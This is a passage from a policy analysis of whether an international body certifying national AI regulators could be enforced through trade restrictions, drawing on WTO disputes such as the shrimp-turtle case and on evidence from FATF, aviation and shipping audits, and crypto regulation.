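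If the dominant exporter of chips and models joined the regime at the start, it could withhold them from non-members, and few states would want to stay out for long. The regime would then depend on that exporter.

### When a large member leaves

The same calculation shows the effect of a departure. A state that has set up its regulator has already paid part of the cost. Suppose that running it costs only 3 a year. In the starting case, the state would then stay as long as members made up more than 15 per cent of its market, so the basic version would survive the loss of several large markets.

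The version that bars members from selling AI to outsiders is more fragile. The hypothetical state joins when members exceed 70 per cent of its market. Once it has set up its regulator, it does better to leave if they fall below 57.5 per cent. Suppose members make up 70 per cent and a country with 15 per cent of the market withdraws, leaving 55 per cent. The law requires the remaining members to stop trading in AI with that country. The state then does better to leave too, which further reduces the members' share of the market for everyone who remains.

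Trager and colleagues warn of such a cascade, which members could stop by going back to the basic version. A long notice period would also help. If a departing country had to wait two years before the restrictions ended, the other members would have time to find new customers, and its voters might elect a government that wanted to stay.

### Online access

A country can easily restrict an airliner by refusing to let it land, but a customer can use an AI model running on a server in another country without anything physical crossing the border. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical products and that export controls would have to evolve.

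The clearest test so far is the American order that led Anthropic to switch off two models for 18 days. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The government relied on a 2018 export control law and on rules that can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as exporting it. Lawyers disagree about whether those rules cover a model that stays on American servers, since a foreigner who queries it doesn't take the software out of the country. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June.

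Rasser mainly objects to how the government made the decision. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way past the models' safeguards, and the order followed about a day later. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, and it is unclear whether anyone independent had checked the claim. Rasser wants a permanent agency to review such claims and choose proportionate remedies. An IAIO finding could provide published reasons for an export ban, at least when the ban concerned a country's regulation rather than a newly discovered flaw in a model.

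Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, but a restriction on uncertified states could depend on customers' location instead. A company can estimate location from a customer's billing address, payment card and internet connection. A determined person can disguise all three, but a bank or manufacturer buying AI for thousands of employees would find this much harder and would take a legal risk by trying.

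Cloud companies could help enforce trade restrictions because developers often rent computing power from them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these companies keep records of large customers, verify their identity and activities, and refuse service to those who break the rules. A cloud company in a member state could decline to host a model from an uncertified country, or to rent thousands of chips to a developer based there. Without such checks, a developer that could not import chips could rent them abroad.

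A cloud company would see only part of what its customers do. According to Heim and colleagues, it could not currently check the training data, or whether a customer had run a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. So it might not know that a model with an unfamiliar name came from a banned developer.

### Models that anyone can download

Export controls are of little use once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone can copy them and no government can recall the copies. The American rule of January 2025 restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted models with published weights. A member state could require its own developers to get permission before publishing weights, but it could not stop a developer in an uncertified state from publishing them.

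Import restrictions could still limit business use. A member could forbid companies to sell products that run on a model from an uncertified jurisdiction, even if the model was free. But a company in a certified state might download such a model, train it a little further on its own data and sell the result under a new name. Trager and colleagues would require that any AI involved in developing a product be trained in a certified jurisdiction. The company would arguably meet that requirement, even though most of the training happened elsewhere. The rule would need to treat a modified model as having the same origin as the model it started from.

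A company could still train a new model on the answers of an uncertified one, and the new model would contain none of the original weights. Investigators could compare the two models' answers, but similar answers might also come from similar training data, so a company accused on that evidence could plausibly deny it.

### AI inside ordinary goods

A car may contain AI that watches the road, recognises the driver's voice and predicts when the brakes will wear out, all from different suppliers. A customs officer can't see any of this by looking at the car. The importer would have to collect a declaration from each supplier, and each supplier might have to ask its own suppliers. If a car depends on 12 suppliers and each declaration independently has a 95 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that all 12 are correct is about 54 per cent.

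Certified wood looks like any other wood, so the Forest Stewardship Council's auditors follow it from one company to the next. Trager and colleagues note that digital goods can also be hard to tell apart, but that techniques exist for marking who owns a file and for showing that nobody has altered it. A certified regulator could keep a register of approved models with a digital fingerprint of each, a short code that changes if anyone changes the file. A carmaker could then check that the model its supplier delivered matched the one on the register.

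Marking models works better for proving that a model comes from a certified jurisdiction than for detecting one that does not, because a supplier with an uncertified model would leave the mark off. Members would therefore have to treat any unmarked model as uncertified. This would burden small developers and the many harmless programs that use a little AI, though exempting small and low-risk models would spare most of them. A fingerprint also doesn't help a customer check a model that runs on someone else's server, since the customer never receives the file.

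Taken literally, the test Trager and colleagues propose covers much more than the AI inside a product. It would apply to a car if an engineer had used a chatbot from an uncertified state to write some of the car's software. Hardly any manufacturer could prove that this had never happened. A workable rule would cover the models that run in a product or provide a service, but not the tools used to design it. Uncertified developers could then still sell coding assistants to manufacturers abroad, unless members restricted those sales separately.

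### New labels and new addresses

A developer could also hide where it trained a model by training it in an uncertified country and selling it through a subsidiary in a certified one. The certified country's regulator should notice that the subsidiary had no data centre, no large cloud bill and no licence for the training run. But a small state that earned fees from such companies might not check them carefully, as some states have failed to do with ships that fly their flag. The IAIO could test for this by choosing a few exported models and asking the regulator to show where they were trained.

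Chips can also reach an uncertified country through a trading company in a certified one, which could buy them legally and send them on. The IAIO's proposed chip registry would make this riskier if owners had to report every sale and inspectors sometimes checked that the chips were still in place. A member that found a diversion could tell the others, as countries do under existing export arrangements.

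The restrictions would work despite some evasion if they put enough of a state's sales at risk to outweigh the cost of compliance. If bans stopped 70 per cent of the sales they covered, the invented state would join once members made up 57 per cent of its market, compared with 40 per cent under perfect enforcement. Officials could concentrate on the largest customers, such as banks, hospitals, phone makers and governments, which buy a lot of AI, keep records and have reputations to lose. A student who downloaded a banned model at home would have almost no effect on a state's incentive to join, though one person with a dangerous enough model could still do harm.

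## Whether trade law allows the restrictions

A state that lost AI exports because it had no certificate could complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 166 members have agreed on common trade rules and a way to settle disputes. A ban on uncertified states would conflict with at least two of those rules, so it would be legal only if an exception applied.

### The rules and the exceptions

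The main agreement on trade in goods is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Under Article I, a member that gives an advantage to one country's product must give it to similar products from every other member. Under the proposal, an importer could not sell a phone whose voice assistant came from an uncertified country, even if it looked and worked like a phone the importer could sell. Article XI allows tariffs but forbids most bans and quotas on imports and exports, so it would cover both a refusal to buy a state's AI and a refusal to sell that state chips.

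Article XX lets members break these rules for certain purposes, including measures "necessary" to protect human life or health. But its opening paragraph forbids them to apply such a measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or that disguises a restriction on trade. So a government has to defend both the purpose of its ban and how the ban treats different countries. Article XXI is a separate exception for essential security interests.

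Trager and colleagues argue that restrictions on AI trade are, at first sight, compatible with these agreements. They rely on the exceptions for health and security, and on the preference for international standards in the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. They admit that lawyers can dispute whether trade law covers AI, but assume it does.

### Is an import ban necessary?

Trager and colleagues describe a four-part test that WTO panels use to decide whether a measure is necessary. A panel considers how important the protected interest is, how much the measure helps protect that interest, how much the measure restricts trade, and whether the government could reasonably use a less restrictive one.

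The importance of public safety should be easy to establish. In 2001 the WTO's appeal judges called the protection of human life and health vital when they upheld France's ban on asbestos. But the argument works only for AI that could seriously hurt people, and the proposed ban would also cover a photo editor or a chess program trained in an uncertified country.

It would be harder to show how much the ban helps. In a 2007 case about Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres, the judges looked for a material contribution to the goal, though they accepted that the benefits might take time to appear. An AI import ban would not stop people from downloading an uncertified model, or stop its developer from selling it elsewhere. Governments would have to argue that the threat of a ban makes other states regulate better. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the race to the bottom that the ban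 is meant to stop.

A complete ban is about as restrictive as a measure can be, so its legality would depend heavily on whether a less restrictive alternative exists. The complaining state has to suggest one that would protect the importing country equally well. It might propose independent tests of each model, or a ban limited to the most capable models. The importing country could answer that tests of a finished model may miss a hidden capability and don't show whether the developer protected the model from theft.

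Trager and colleagues think their restrictions would probably be legal under trade law if they were effective, because they would follow standards agreed between governments. This argument is convincing for frontier models but much less so for ordinary products, because a government could check a chess program without judging the whole country it came from.

### Shrimp from uncertified countries

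In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp from countries whose regulations it had not certified, and the resulting dispute is the closest precedent for an AI ban. Shrimp trawlers often catch and drown sea turtles. In 1987 the United States issued regulations requiring its own trawlers to fit their nets with an escape hatch called a turtle excluder device. In 1989 Congress passed a law, known as Section 609, that banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that harm turtles but exempted certified countries.

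According to the WTO Appellate Body's *United States* (1998), a country whose trawlers endangered turtles could be certified to export shrimp to the United States if it adopted a regulatory programme comparable to the American one and enforced it credibly. The US State Department decided each year whether to certify a country. The ban on shrimp from uncertified countries initially applied only to the wider Caribbean and western Atlantic, where 14 countries had three years to adapt. In December 1995 an American court ordered the government to extend the ban worldwide by 1 May 1996, which left all other countries four months.

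India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO and won, but the judges did not object to the law's aim. They classed turtles as an exhaustible natural resource, which Article XX also protects, and found the ban closely related to conserving them. They also noted that American trawlers faced similar rules. The United States argued that its conservation goal justified treating countries differently. The judges replied that, whatever the ban's purpose, they still had to examine how officials applied it.

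The judges found several faults in how the United States applied its shrimp import ban. American officials in practice demanded "essentially the same" programme as their own and ignored other ways of protecting turtles. They turned away shrimp from an uncertified country's waters even if it was caught with excluder devices. The United States had negotiated a turtle convention with countries in the Americas but had made no serious attempt to negotiate with the four Asian countries that complained. It had also given some countries far more time and help than others. *Understanding the WTO* mentions technical and financial assistance that the four did not get. The judges also called the certification process arbitrary, partly because a country that failed got no hearing, written reasons or appeal.

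The United States kept both the law and the ban but rewrote its guidelines in 1999. A country could now qualify without excluder devices if it showed that its programme was comparably effective. Officials had to consider local fishing conditions, give a country reasons before refusing it, suggest what it could do to qualify, and look at any further evidence it sent. The United States also took part in negotiations on a turtle agreement for the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia.

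Malaysia complained again, arguing that the United States had to conclude an agreement before it could ban anyone's shrimp, and that it was still imposing its own policy on other countries. The WTO Appellate Body's *United States* (2001) rejected both arguments. If a country had to conclude an agreement first, any other party to the talks could veto its ban by refusing to sign. Requiring comparable effectiveness left exporting countries enough freedom to choose their own methods. The judges approved the ban only as long as the United States kept making serious efforts to reach an agreement. Malaysia had never applied for a certificate, so the judges did not decide whether it would have received one.

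### What the shrimp rulings mean for AI

A ban on countries that had not adopted identical AI rules would probably fail, as the original shrimp guidelines did. If IAIO members required countries to copy the 2023 licensing scheme, a country that controlled the same risks in another way could cite the 1998 ruling. Requiring equally effective rules is therefore legally safer and more acceptable to governments.

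A bigger problem for the proposal is that a careful AI developer in an uncertified state would be in the same position as the trawlers whose shrimp were turned away despite being caught with excluder devices. The IAIO's members could answer that an inspector can see an excluder device on a boat, whereas only a competent regulator can vouch for how a company trained and guarded a model. That is a good answer for frontier models. For other products, members could let a developer prove that its model was safe, perhaps through an independent test. But each exemption would reduce the pressure on the developer's government, and that pressure is the purpose of certifying states. American officials faced a similar choice. Their 1999 guidelines admitted shrimp from uncertified countries if they were caught with excluder devices, but an American court then ruled that this violated Section 609.

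The founders of the IAIO would also have to negotiate seriously with every country whose exports they planned to ban, though the negotiations wouldn't have to succeed. If the founders negotiated with Japan for two years but sent China a finished text, China could cite the American failure to negotiate with the four Asian countries. The founders would also need to offer every country similar deadlines and similar help in setting up a regulator.

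Exempting friendly countries or domestic companies would be legally risky. Brazil lost the tyre case partly because it let in retreaded tyres from its partners in Mercosur, a South American trade bloc. In 2005 the United States lost a case about its ban on foreign online gambling, partly because it had not shown that its ban on remote betting on horse races also applied to American companies. An IAIO member that banned uncertified AI while its own regulator had no certificate would find the ban very hard to defend.

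The IAIO would have one advantage over the State Department, because its findings would come from an international body, and the 1998 judges objected that American agencies alone had designed and run the shrimp scheme. But AI bans would face a harder test than the shrimp ban did, because a health measure has to be necessary, while a conservation measure only has to relate to its goal.

### International standards and waivers

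Under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments should base their product rules on international standards where suitable ones exist. If a rule has a legitimate aim such as safety and follows an international standard, a panel presumes that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and the complaining state has to prove otherwise. Trager and colleagues suggest the IAIO could write the standards, which would give members' bans this protection.

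Only some bodies can set an international standard in this sense. In a 2012 dispute over American labels for dolphin-safe tuna, the appeal judges refused to recognise a regional body's standard because new countries could join the body only by invitation. An IAIO that began as a club of selected states could be rejected for the same reason until it opened its membership to every WTO member. The agreement covers rules about products and the processes used to make them, and a judgment that a country's regulator has too few inspectors is arguably not such a rule.

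Members could instead ask the WTO for a waiver, as they did for the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme meant to keep diamonds that finance rebel armies out of legal trade. Its participants may not trade rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme. In 2003 the WTO waived the rules that this ban might break. A waiver for AI would settle most of the legal questions, but WTO members normally decide by consensus, so a large state that expected to fail certification could block it.

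### The security exception

Under Article XXI, a member may take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The United States has long argued that this wording lets each government decide for itself whether its actions qualify. WTO panels have rejected this reading since 2019 because the article also lists the circumstances in which a government can use it, including supplies for armed forces and a "war or other emergency in international relations".

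| Dispute | Restriction | Ruling on the security defence |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine against Russia (2019) | Limits on goods crossing Russia | Accepted, because relations had been in an emergency since 2014 |
| Qatar against Saudi Arabia (2020) | Obstacles to protecting a Qatari broadcaster's rights | Accepted in part, but it did not excuse the failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster |
| China and others against the United States (2022) | Tariffs on steel and aluminium | Rejected, because there was no emergency of the required kind |
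| Hong Kong against the United States (2022) | A rule that Hong Kong goods carry a "China" label | Rejected, because tensions were not serious enough |

On this reading, the exception could cover a refusal to sell advanced chips to a military rival, since armies use them too. It is a poor fit for a general ban on uncertified states, because an understaffed regulator in a friendly country is not an emergency in international relations. A government that claimed such an emergency would also undermine the IAIO's message that its findings are technical. The exception also covers action under the UN Charter to maintain peace, so a Security Council resolution could support a ban, but the United States and China could each veto it.

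The United States does not accept the panels' reading and appealed both rulings it lost. When China complained in December 2022 about American controls on advanced chips, the United States answered that national security was not a matter for WTO judges.

### Goods, services or neither

A car with AI in it is a good, while answering customers' questions with a model on a company's own servers is a service. A model that customers download could be either. The General Agreement on Trade in Services has its own exceptions for health and security, and its ban on quotas applies only to the kinds of service that a member has promised to open to foreign companies. A country that had made no promise covering AI could shut out all foreign AI services. It would still have a legal problem if it banned only those from uncertified states, because the duty to treat other members equally applies to nearly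 all services.

Many governments made their promises in the 1990s, before anyone sold AI over the internet, but older promises can cover newer technology. In a case about Chinese restrictions on publications and music, the appeal judges held that China's promise to open the distribution of sound recordings included electronic distribution. A promise to open computer services could likewise cover access to a chatbot. Trager and colleagues rely on the ruling when they assume that trade law applies to AI.

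WTO members have become less united on digital trade. From 1998 they agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads, but the agreement lapsed on 30 March 2026 when they failed to renew it in Cameroon. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports that members still disagree about how the rules on goods, services and intellectual property apply to digital trade. By May, 60 members had accepted a separate agreement that permanently forbids such duties. The lapse does not make an AI ban lawful, because it concerns duties, but a panel judging a ban would have little agreement among governments to rely on.

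### A ruling that the loser can freeze

The Appellate Body that decided the shrimp case has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments as members' terms ended. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal to it, and the panel's ruling has no legal force while the appeal is pending. Governments had filed such appeals 25 times by September 2026, according to Mail & Guardian. The United States filed one in February over a ruling on its Inflation Reduction Act tax credits (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

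The blockage shows no sign of ending. On 24 November 2026, Colombia made the 102nd proposal to start filling the vacancies, on behalf of 132 members, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused again because it believes the judges invented rights and obligations that members never agreed to. At the same meeting, it blocked Brazil's first request for a panel on new American duties, one of which followed an investigation into allegations about forced labour. A government can block only the first request, so Brazil can get its panel by asking again.

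As an alternative, some members have promised under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement to send appeals to arbitrators and accept the result. The WTO's director-general counted 61 participating members and two completed appeals, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. The EU and China both belong, so China could get a binding ruling on a European AI ban. The United States doesn't belong, so it could freeze a ruling against an American ban.

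Part of the system still works. EIN Presswire also reports that members brought 22 new disputes in two years, and that five panel rulings took effect without an appeal. Since 2021, EU law has also allowed the EU to retaliate when a country freezes a ruling in this way. Small states have no comparable tool, and they gained little even when appeals worked. After Antigua and Barbuda won the online gambling case, arbitrators limited its retaliation against the United States to $21 million a year.

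WTO cases are also slow compared with how quickly AI changes. The shrimp dispute took five years, from the first complaint in October 1996 to the final ruling in October 2001. The WTO generally doesn't make a losing government pay for past harm, so a member could keep an unlawful AI ban for years and lift it only after losing the case.

Large importing states could therefore enforce an IAIO ban whether or not it was lawful. That makes certification easier to enforce, but a state that the IAIO had unfairly denied certification would have no effective legal remedy. The IAIO's members could promise not to appeal panel rulings on their AI bans while the Appellate Body cannot sit. They would give up little if their bans were lawful, and a small excluded state could get a ruling that the importing country couldn't block by appealing.

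## What the record in aviation, shipping and finance shows

A trade ban is worth the legal trouble only if the threat of one makes governments regulate better. Trager and colleagues cite two trends as evidence that it does. By FATF's standards, the share of countries with satisfactory laws and powers against money laundering rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. Air accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year governments signed ICAO's convention, to 23 in 2019.

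### What the two figures leave out

The aviation figure understates how much safer flying became. Airlines carried about 9 million passengers in 1945 and about 4.5 billion in 2019, so accidents per passenger became roughly 900 times rarer. But ICAO only began auditing states in 1999. The improvement over the first 55 years came from jet engines, radar, better weather forecasts, flight simulators and crash investigations, as well as the common standards that governments adopted long before anyone audited them.

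The FATF figure is more relevant because FATF was evaluating countries throughout the period. However, FATF rewrote its standards in 2012 and started its next round of evaluations in 2014, so the earlier figure must rest on an older version of the rules. Countries can also ask FATF to raise a compliance rating when they pass a new law, as the United States did in 2024, which pushes the compliance figure up between evaluations. Effectiveness ratings normally stay the same until the next full evaluation.

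There is also no comparison group, because almost every country belongs to FATF's network. A government might adopt laws against money laundering to protect its own economy or because it is giving in to international pressure (Nershi 2024). A worldwide average can't separate these two reasons, or separate FATF's pressure from that of the UN Security Council, which since 2001 has required every state to make terrorist financing a crime.

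### Listing and new laws

A better test compares countries that FATF has listed with those it has not. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listed countries were quicker to pass laws against terrorist financing. She argues that banks and investors treat the list as information about risk. They may then lend less to a listed country, and businesses there press the government to comply. In Thailand and the Philippines, industry groups pushed for reform because they feared the lists.

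FATF lists countries because their laws are weak, so listed countries have more laws left to pass than unlisted ones, and some would have passed them anyway. Still, FATF gives listed countries plans that name the missing laws, and one official told the political scientist Jason Sharman that the prospect of blacklisting concentrated policymakers' minds like "a gun to the head".

FATF began its first blacklist in 2000, and by 2006 the list was empty. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, nevertheless describe the results as mixed, with some countries complying only partly. FATF's members suspended the blacklisting process largely because the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) strongly criticised it.

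The evidence that listing speeds up legislation is therefore fairly good. It is less clear whether listed countries lose money, which is supposed to be why they act.

### Does money stay away from listed countries?

Morse also found that banks' cross-border liabilities, mainly deposits and debt, fell by about 15 per cent when FATF listed a country. Case-Ruchala and Nance repeated her analysis and noticed that it dropped every observation with a missing value for any control variable, such as inflation or public debt, which reduced the number of listed countries from 47 to 10. When they removed the control variables and put all 47 countries back, the effect became too small to distinguish from zero. They also found no fall in foreign purchases of shares and bonds or, in later work, in foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

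Two larger studies did find losses. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 mostly emerging and developing countries for the IMF, using a method that selects the most relevant control variables from a long list. They estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when FATF grey-listed a country. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, estimated the fall at 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. They also found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points when FATF published its decision.

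| Study | Listed countries in the sample | Period | Effect on money coming in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morse | 10 | 2010–2015 | Bank liabilities down about 15% |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance | 47 | 2010–2015 | No clear effect |
| Kida and Paetzold | About 42 | 2000–2017 | Down 7.6% of GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | 45 | 2000–2024 | Down 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

For a country that produces $10 billion of goods and services in a quarter, Kida and Paetzold's estimate implies a loss of $760 million in that quarter, and Lagarda and Verastegui's implies a loss of $130 million to $260 million. The smaller estimate is more believable because it comes from newer data and two different methods, and because it separates the effect of the listing from the effect of what banks already knew. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) also found a modest effect in records from SWIFT, the network that banks use to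 send payment instructions. Listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad, but sent about as many as before.

Both larger studies have a milder form of the problem in Morse's study. Kida and Paetzold counted 78 countries that FATF had listed at least once, but only about 42 had the quarterly data they needed. Lagarda and Verastegui also had to leave out listed countries with inadequate data, which are often the poorest countries. Some of the missing money may have moved to cash, informal transfer systems or cryptocurrencies, which their figures don't cover.

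Case-Ruchala and Nance argue that governments change their laws to avoid being listed by FATF because they believe listing will be expensive, even though it does little damage. In their account, banks check their customers against dozens of lists and buy detailed risk profiles of individual clients from specialist companies, so they learn little they need from FATF's lists. If they are right, the threat of listing could stop working once enough governments noticed how small the harm is.

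An IAIO ban would depend less on people's beliefs than the grey list does, because customs officers and chip exporters would have to apply it by law. In that respect it would be closer to the American aviation ratings. When Mexico lost its top rating, its airlines could not add flights to the United States, regardless of their reputation.

### Laws that nobody uses

A country can pass every law FATF recommends without catching many money launderers. FATF's 2022 *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance* recorded a rise in technical compliance to 76 per cent, but 97 per cent of the countries assessed received a low or moderate rating for how well their banks and other businesses prevented laundering.

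Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested some of these businesses in *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as consultants, they emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients, in 182 countries, and asked for companies whose owners nobody could trace. FATF's standards require such firms to identify their customers. In 48 per cent of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent it did not ask for any.

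Firms in tax havens were stricter than those in rich countries. FATF had blacklisted several havens in 2000, including the Cayman Islands, but had never listed the United States, where firms did badly. This is some of the best evidence that outside pressure changes what companies do, as well as which laws countries pass. It also suggests that countries change less when they escape the pressure.

Evidence about crime itself is much weaker. Ronald Pol, in *Anti-money laundering* (2020), estimated that the anti-money-laundering system stops less than 0.1 per cent of criminal money, and that complying with it costs businesses more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. The percentage is only rough, because nobody knows how much criminal money there is, and it doesn't account for criminals whom the controls deter. But after more than thirty years of FATF, its supporters can't point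 to a measured fall in money laundering either. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their results concern financial flows, not whether listing reduces crime.

FATF has responded by giving results more weight in its new round of evaluations. It is reasonable to expect results to lag behind laws, since laws have to exist before anyone can enforce them, but the lag has been long. A government that has earned a good rating for its laws also has less reason to pay for inspectors.

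### Who pays

Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries that were more open to trade and foreign capital. Removal from the grey list restored only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows. They think foreign banks that have closed their accounts with a country's banks are slow to reopen them because rebuilding the relationship is expensive.

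Studies differ on whether a listed country also receives less aid. A 2023 study by De Koker and colleagues linked grey-listing to lower aid and lending from international institutions, but Case-Ruchala and Nance found no effect on World Bank aid. In 2025, Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues argued that listing can trap developing countries in repeated rounds of superficial compliance while imposing real economic costs.

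The burden is harder to defend because it doesn't fall on the countries that launder most. Afronomicslaw's *Grey-Listing, Global Anti-Money Laundering Regulation and the Classic Divide* points out that Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg and Japan, which it counts among the largest suppliers of financial secrecy, have never been listed for failing to meet the standards. FATF evaluated Canada in 2016 and didn't list it, but studies from 2017 to 2022 revealed rampant money laundering in British Columbia.

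FATF's supporters can reply that a penalty must do some harm to work as an incentive, and that its listing rules now favour reviewing richer countries and give the poorest more help. But the need for an incentive doesn't justify harm that continues after a government has done everything asked of it. An AI certifier could avoid much of this problem because its restrictions would be written in law and could end the day the finding was lifted, though foreign customers who had switched to another supplier might not come back.

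### Do better regulators mean fewer accidents?

Aviation audits have changed regulators. After ICAO raised a safety concern about Thailand in 2015, the country replaced its aviation department with a new authority and made its airlines recertify. Mexico's Congress amended its aviation law twice to regain the country's US aviation safety rating.

It is hard to test whether such reforms prevent crashes, because fatal accidents are rare. Suppose a country has 100,000 flights a year and a fatal accident happens once in every 2 million. It should expect one accident every 20 years, or one every 10 years if a weak regulator doubled the risk. The chance of a decade without a fatal accident would be 61 per cent under the good regulator and 37 per cent under the weak one, so a clean record is poor evidence of good regulation.

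Comparing countries gives only limited evidence of whether audits reduce crashes. States with high audit scores are mostly rich, and rich states also have newer aircraft, better airports and more experienced pilots. Their airlines would probably crash less often even if audits had no effect.

A fairer test would follow the same countries over time, but ICAO has only 89 pairs of audits to compare. If each of those countries averaged one fatal accident every 20 years, the whole group would have about 22 in five years. That is too few to show a moderate difference between the countries that improved and those that got worse.

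Shipping has more accidents than aviation, but its audits are newer. The insurer Allianz reports that the world lost more than 200 large ships a year in the early 1990s and now loses about 30. Most of this improvement came before IMO's audits of states became compulsory in 2016, so it is weak evidence of what the audits achieved.

Inspections of individual ships in foreign ports have a better record. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, analysed about 4,000 inspections in Sweden between 1996 and 2001 and found that ships had 63 per cent fewer deficiencies at their next inspection. Some of the deficiencies would have been repaired anyway, but the result fits the idea that owners fix their ships when an inspector can stop them from leaving port. It is evidence for inspecting the things that can cause harm, which a body that assessed only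 regulators would leave to others.

### Treaties in general

FATF, ICAO and IMO are only three organisations and may be unusually successful. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties across many subjects and combined the results of the 82 most rigorous. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, security and shipping mostly did not. In those areas, enforcement mechanisms were the only feature under the negotiators' control that seemed able to improve results.

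This helps the case for certification, which would enforce its standards through trade. But the IAIO would deal with safety, and a trade penalty doesn't turn a safety agreement into a trade treaty. Trade treaties may work well because each government quickly gains something it wants, such as lower tariffs for its exporters. Under the IAIO, a government would have to pay for a regulator immediately, while the benefit would be avoiding a disaster.

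### Seven years of regulating cryptocurrency

FATF has already tried to judge how states regulate a fast-moving digital industry. In October 2018 it extended its Recommendation 15 to virtual assets, such as cryptocurrencies, and to the companies that handle them, such as exchanges. It added detailed requirements in June 2019. Countries must assess the risks, license or register the companies, supervise them and punish violations. Under the Travel Rule, the companies must also pass on the names of senders and recipients, as banks do.

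Seven years later, most countries still fall short. FATF's seventh *Targeted Update* (2026) reports that evaluators had rated 149 jurisdictions on the Recommendation by April 2026. One was fully compliant, 51 largely compliant, 64 partially compliant and 33 not compliant.

| Year | Jurisdictions rated largely compliant |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 23% |
| 2023 | 25% |
| 2024 | 25% |
| 2025 | 29% |
| 2026 | 34% |

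At this pace, it would take roughly another 14 years to reach the 76 per cent that FATF reported for its standards as a whole in 2022. That may be too pessimistic, since evaluators had rated only about 50 jurisdictions in 2022, and many of those added since have less capacity. But stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to the value of a normal currency) and financial services that run on software with no obvious owner have spread in the meantime, and FATF published separate reports on both in 2026.

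Governments also rate themselves much higher than evaluators do. FATF surveyed 147 jurisdictions and did not check their answers. Of those that answered the question, 86 per cent said they had assessed the risks of virtual assets, but evaluators found that only 48 of 149 jurisdictions met or mostly met the requirement to assess the risks and act on them. In the survey, 73 per cent said they required companies to have a licence or register, but evaluators were satisfied with the requirements in only 40 per cent of jurisdictions. Some governments reported inspecting a company but also said they had never licensed or registered one. An AI certifier that relied on questionnaires would get similarly unreliable answers.

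The gap between passing a law and applying it is as wide for the Travel Rule as in the rest of FATF's work. In the survey, 91 of 109 jurisdictions had passed laws to implement the rule. According to the main text of the update, 55 of those 91 had not yet taken any supervisory or enforcement action under them, though the summary gives the share as almost half.

The share of governments that ban some or all virtual-asset companies rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to 23 per cent in 2026. FATF allows such bans, but they still have to be enforced, and five of the 21 governments with a total ban reported no action against illegal operators. Evaluators rated only six of the 33 jurisdictions with full or partial bans largely compliant. A small state might likewise try to earn an AI certificate easily by banning frontier training, so the IAIO would have to ask how that state would detect an illegal run.

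Companies based abroad are another difficulty. Of the 114 jurisdictions that require licences, 39 apply the requirement both to local companies and to certain companies based abroad. Regulators have made the least progress with software that has no obvious owner. While 44 of 142 jurisdictions said their measures covered such services, only four required a licence or registration and two had issued one. Regulators often can't work out who controls the service, and they would face a similar problem with AI models that anyone can download.

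There has been some progress. More countries have laws and supervisors than before FATF acted, and more of the governments with total bans now enforce them. The standard also focuses attention on the right places, because the jurisdictions that FATF tracks most closely hold about 97 per cent of the market, according to its statement on the update. Even so, a financial company in Cambodia laundered at least $4 billion between 2021 and 2025, well after the standard took effect.

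### From banks and airlines to AI

The finding most likely to carry over to AI is that governments pass laws when they fear losing access to a market. An IAIO could probably get a medium-sized state to license its developers and data centres within a few years. The record gives much less reason to expect the regulator to use its powers. FATF waited until its second round to test for this, but an IAIO would need to do so from the first audit.

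Almost all of this evidence comes from countries with little power over the body that judged them. The United States and China are far more powerful, and the American retreat on company ownership rules is a discouraging precedent. The penalty that worked on Thailand or the Cayman Islands has never been tested on a country whose products everyone else wants to buy.

Because there are few AI developers to supervise, an auditor could look at every licence that a national regulator has issued, whereas FATF's evaluators can only sample a country's thousands of banks. But with so few firms, nobody could use statistics to find out whether certification worked. Even the nearly 40 million flights that airlines made in 2019 produced too few crashes to test one country's regulator. With a handful of developers each training a few frontier models a year, whether a disaster happened in a given decade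 would be weak evidence of how good the regulator was.

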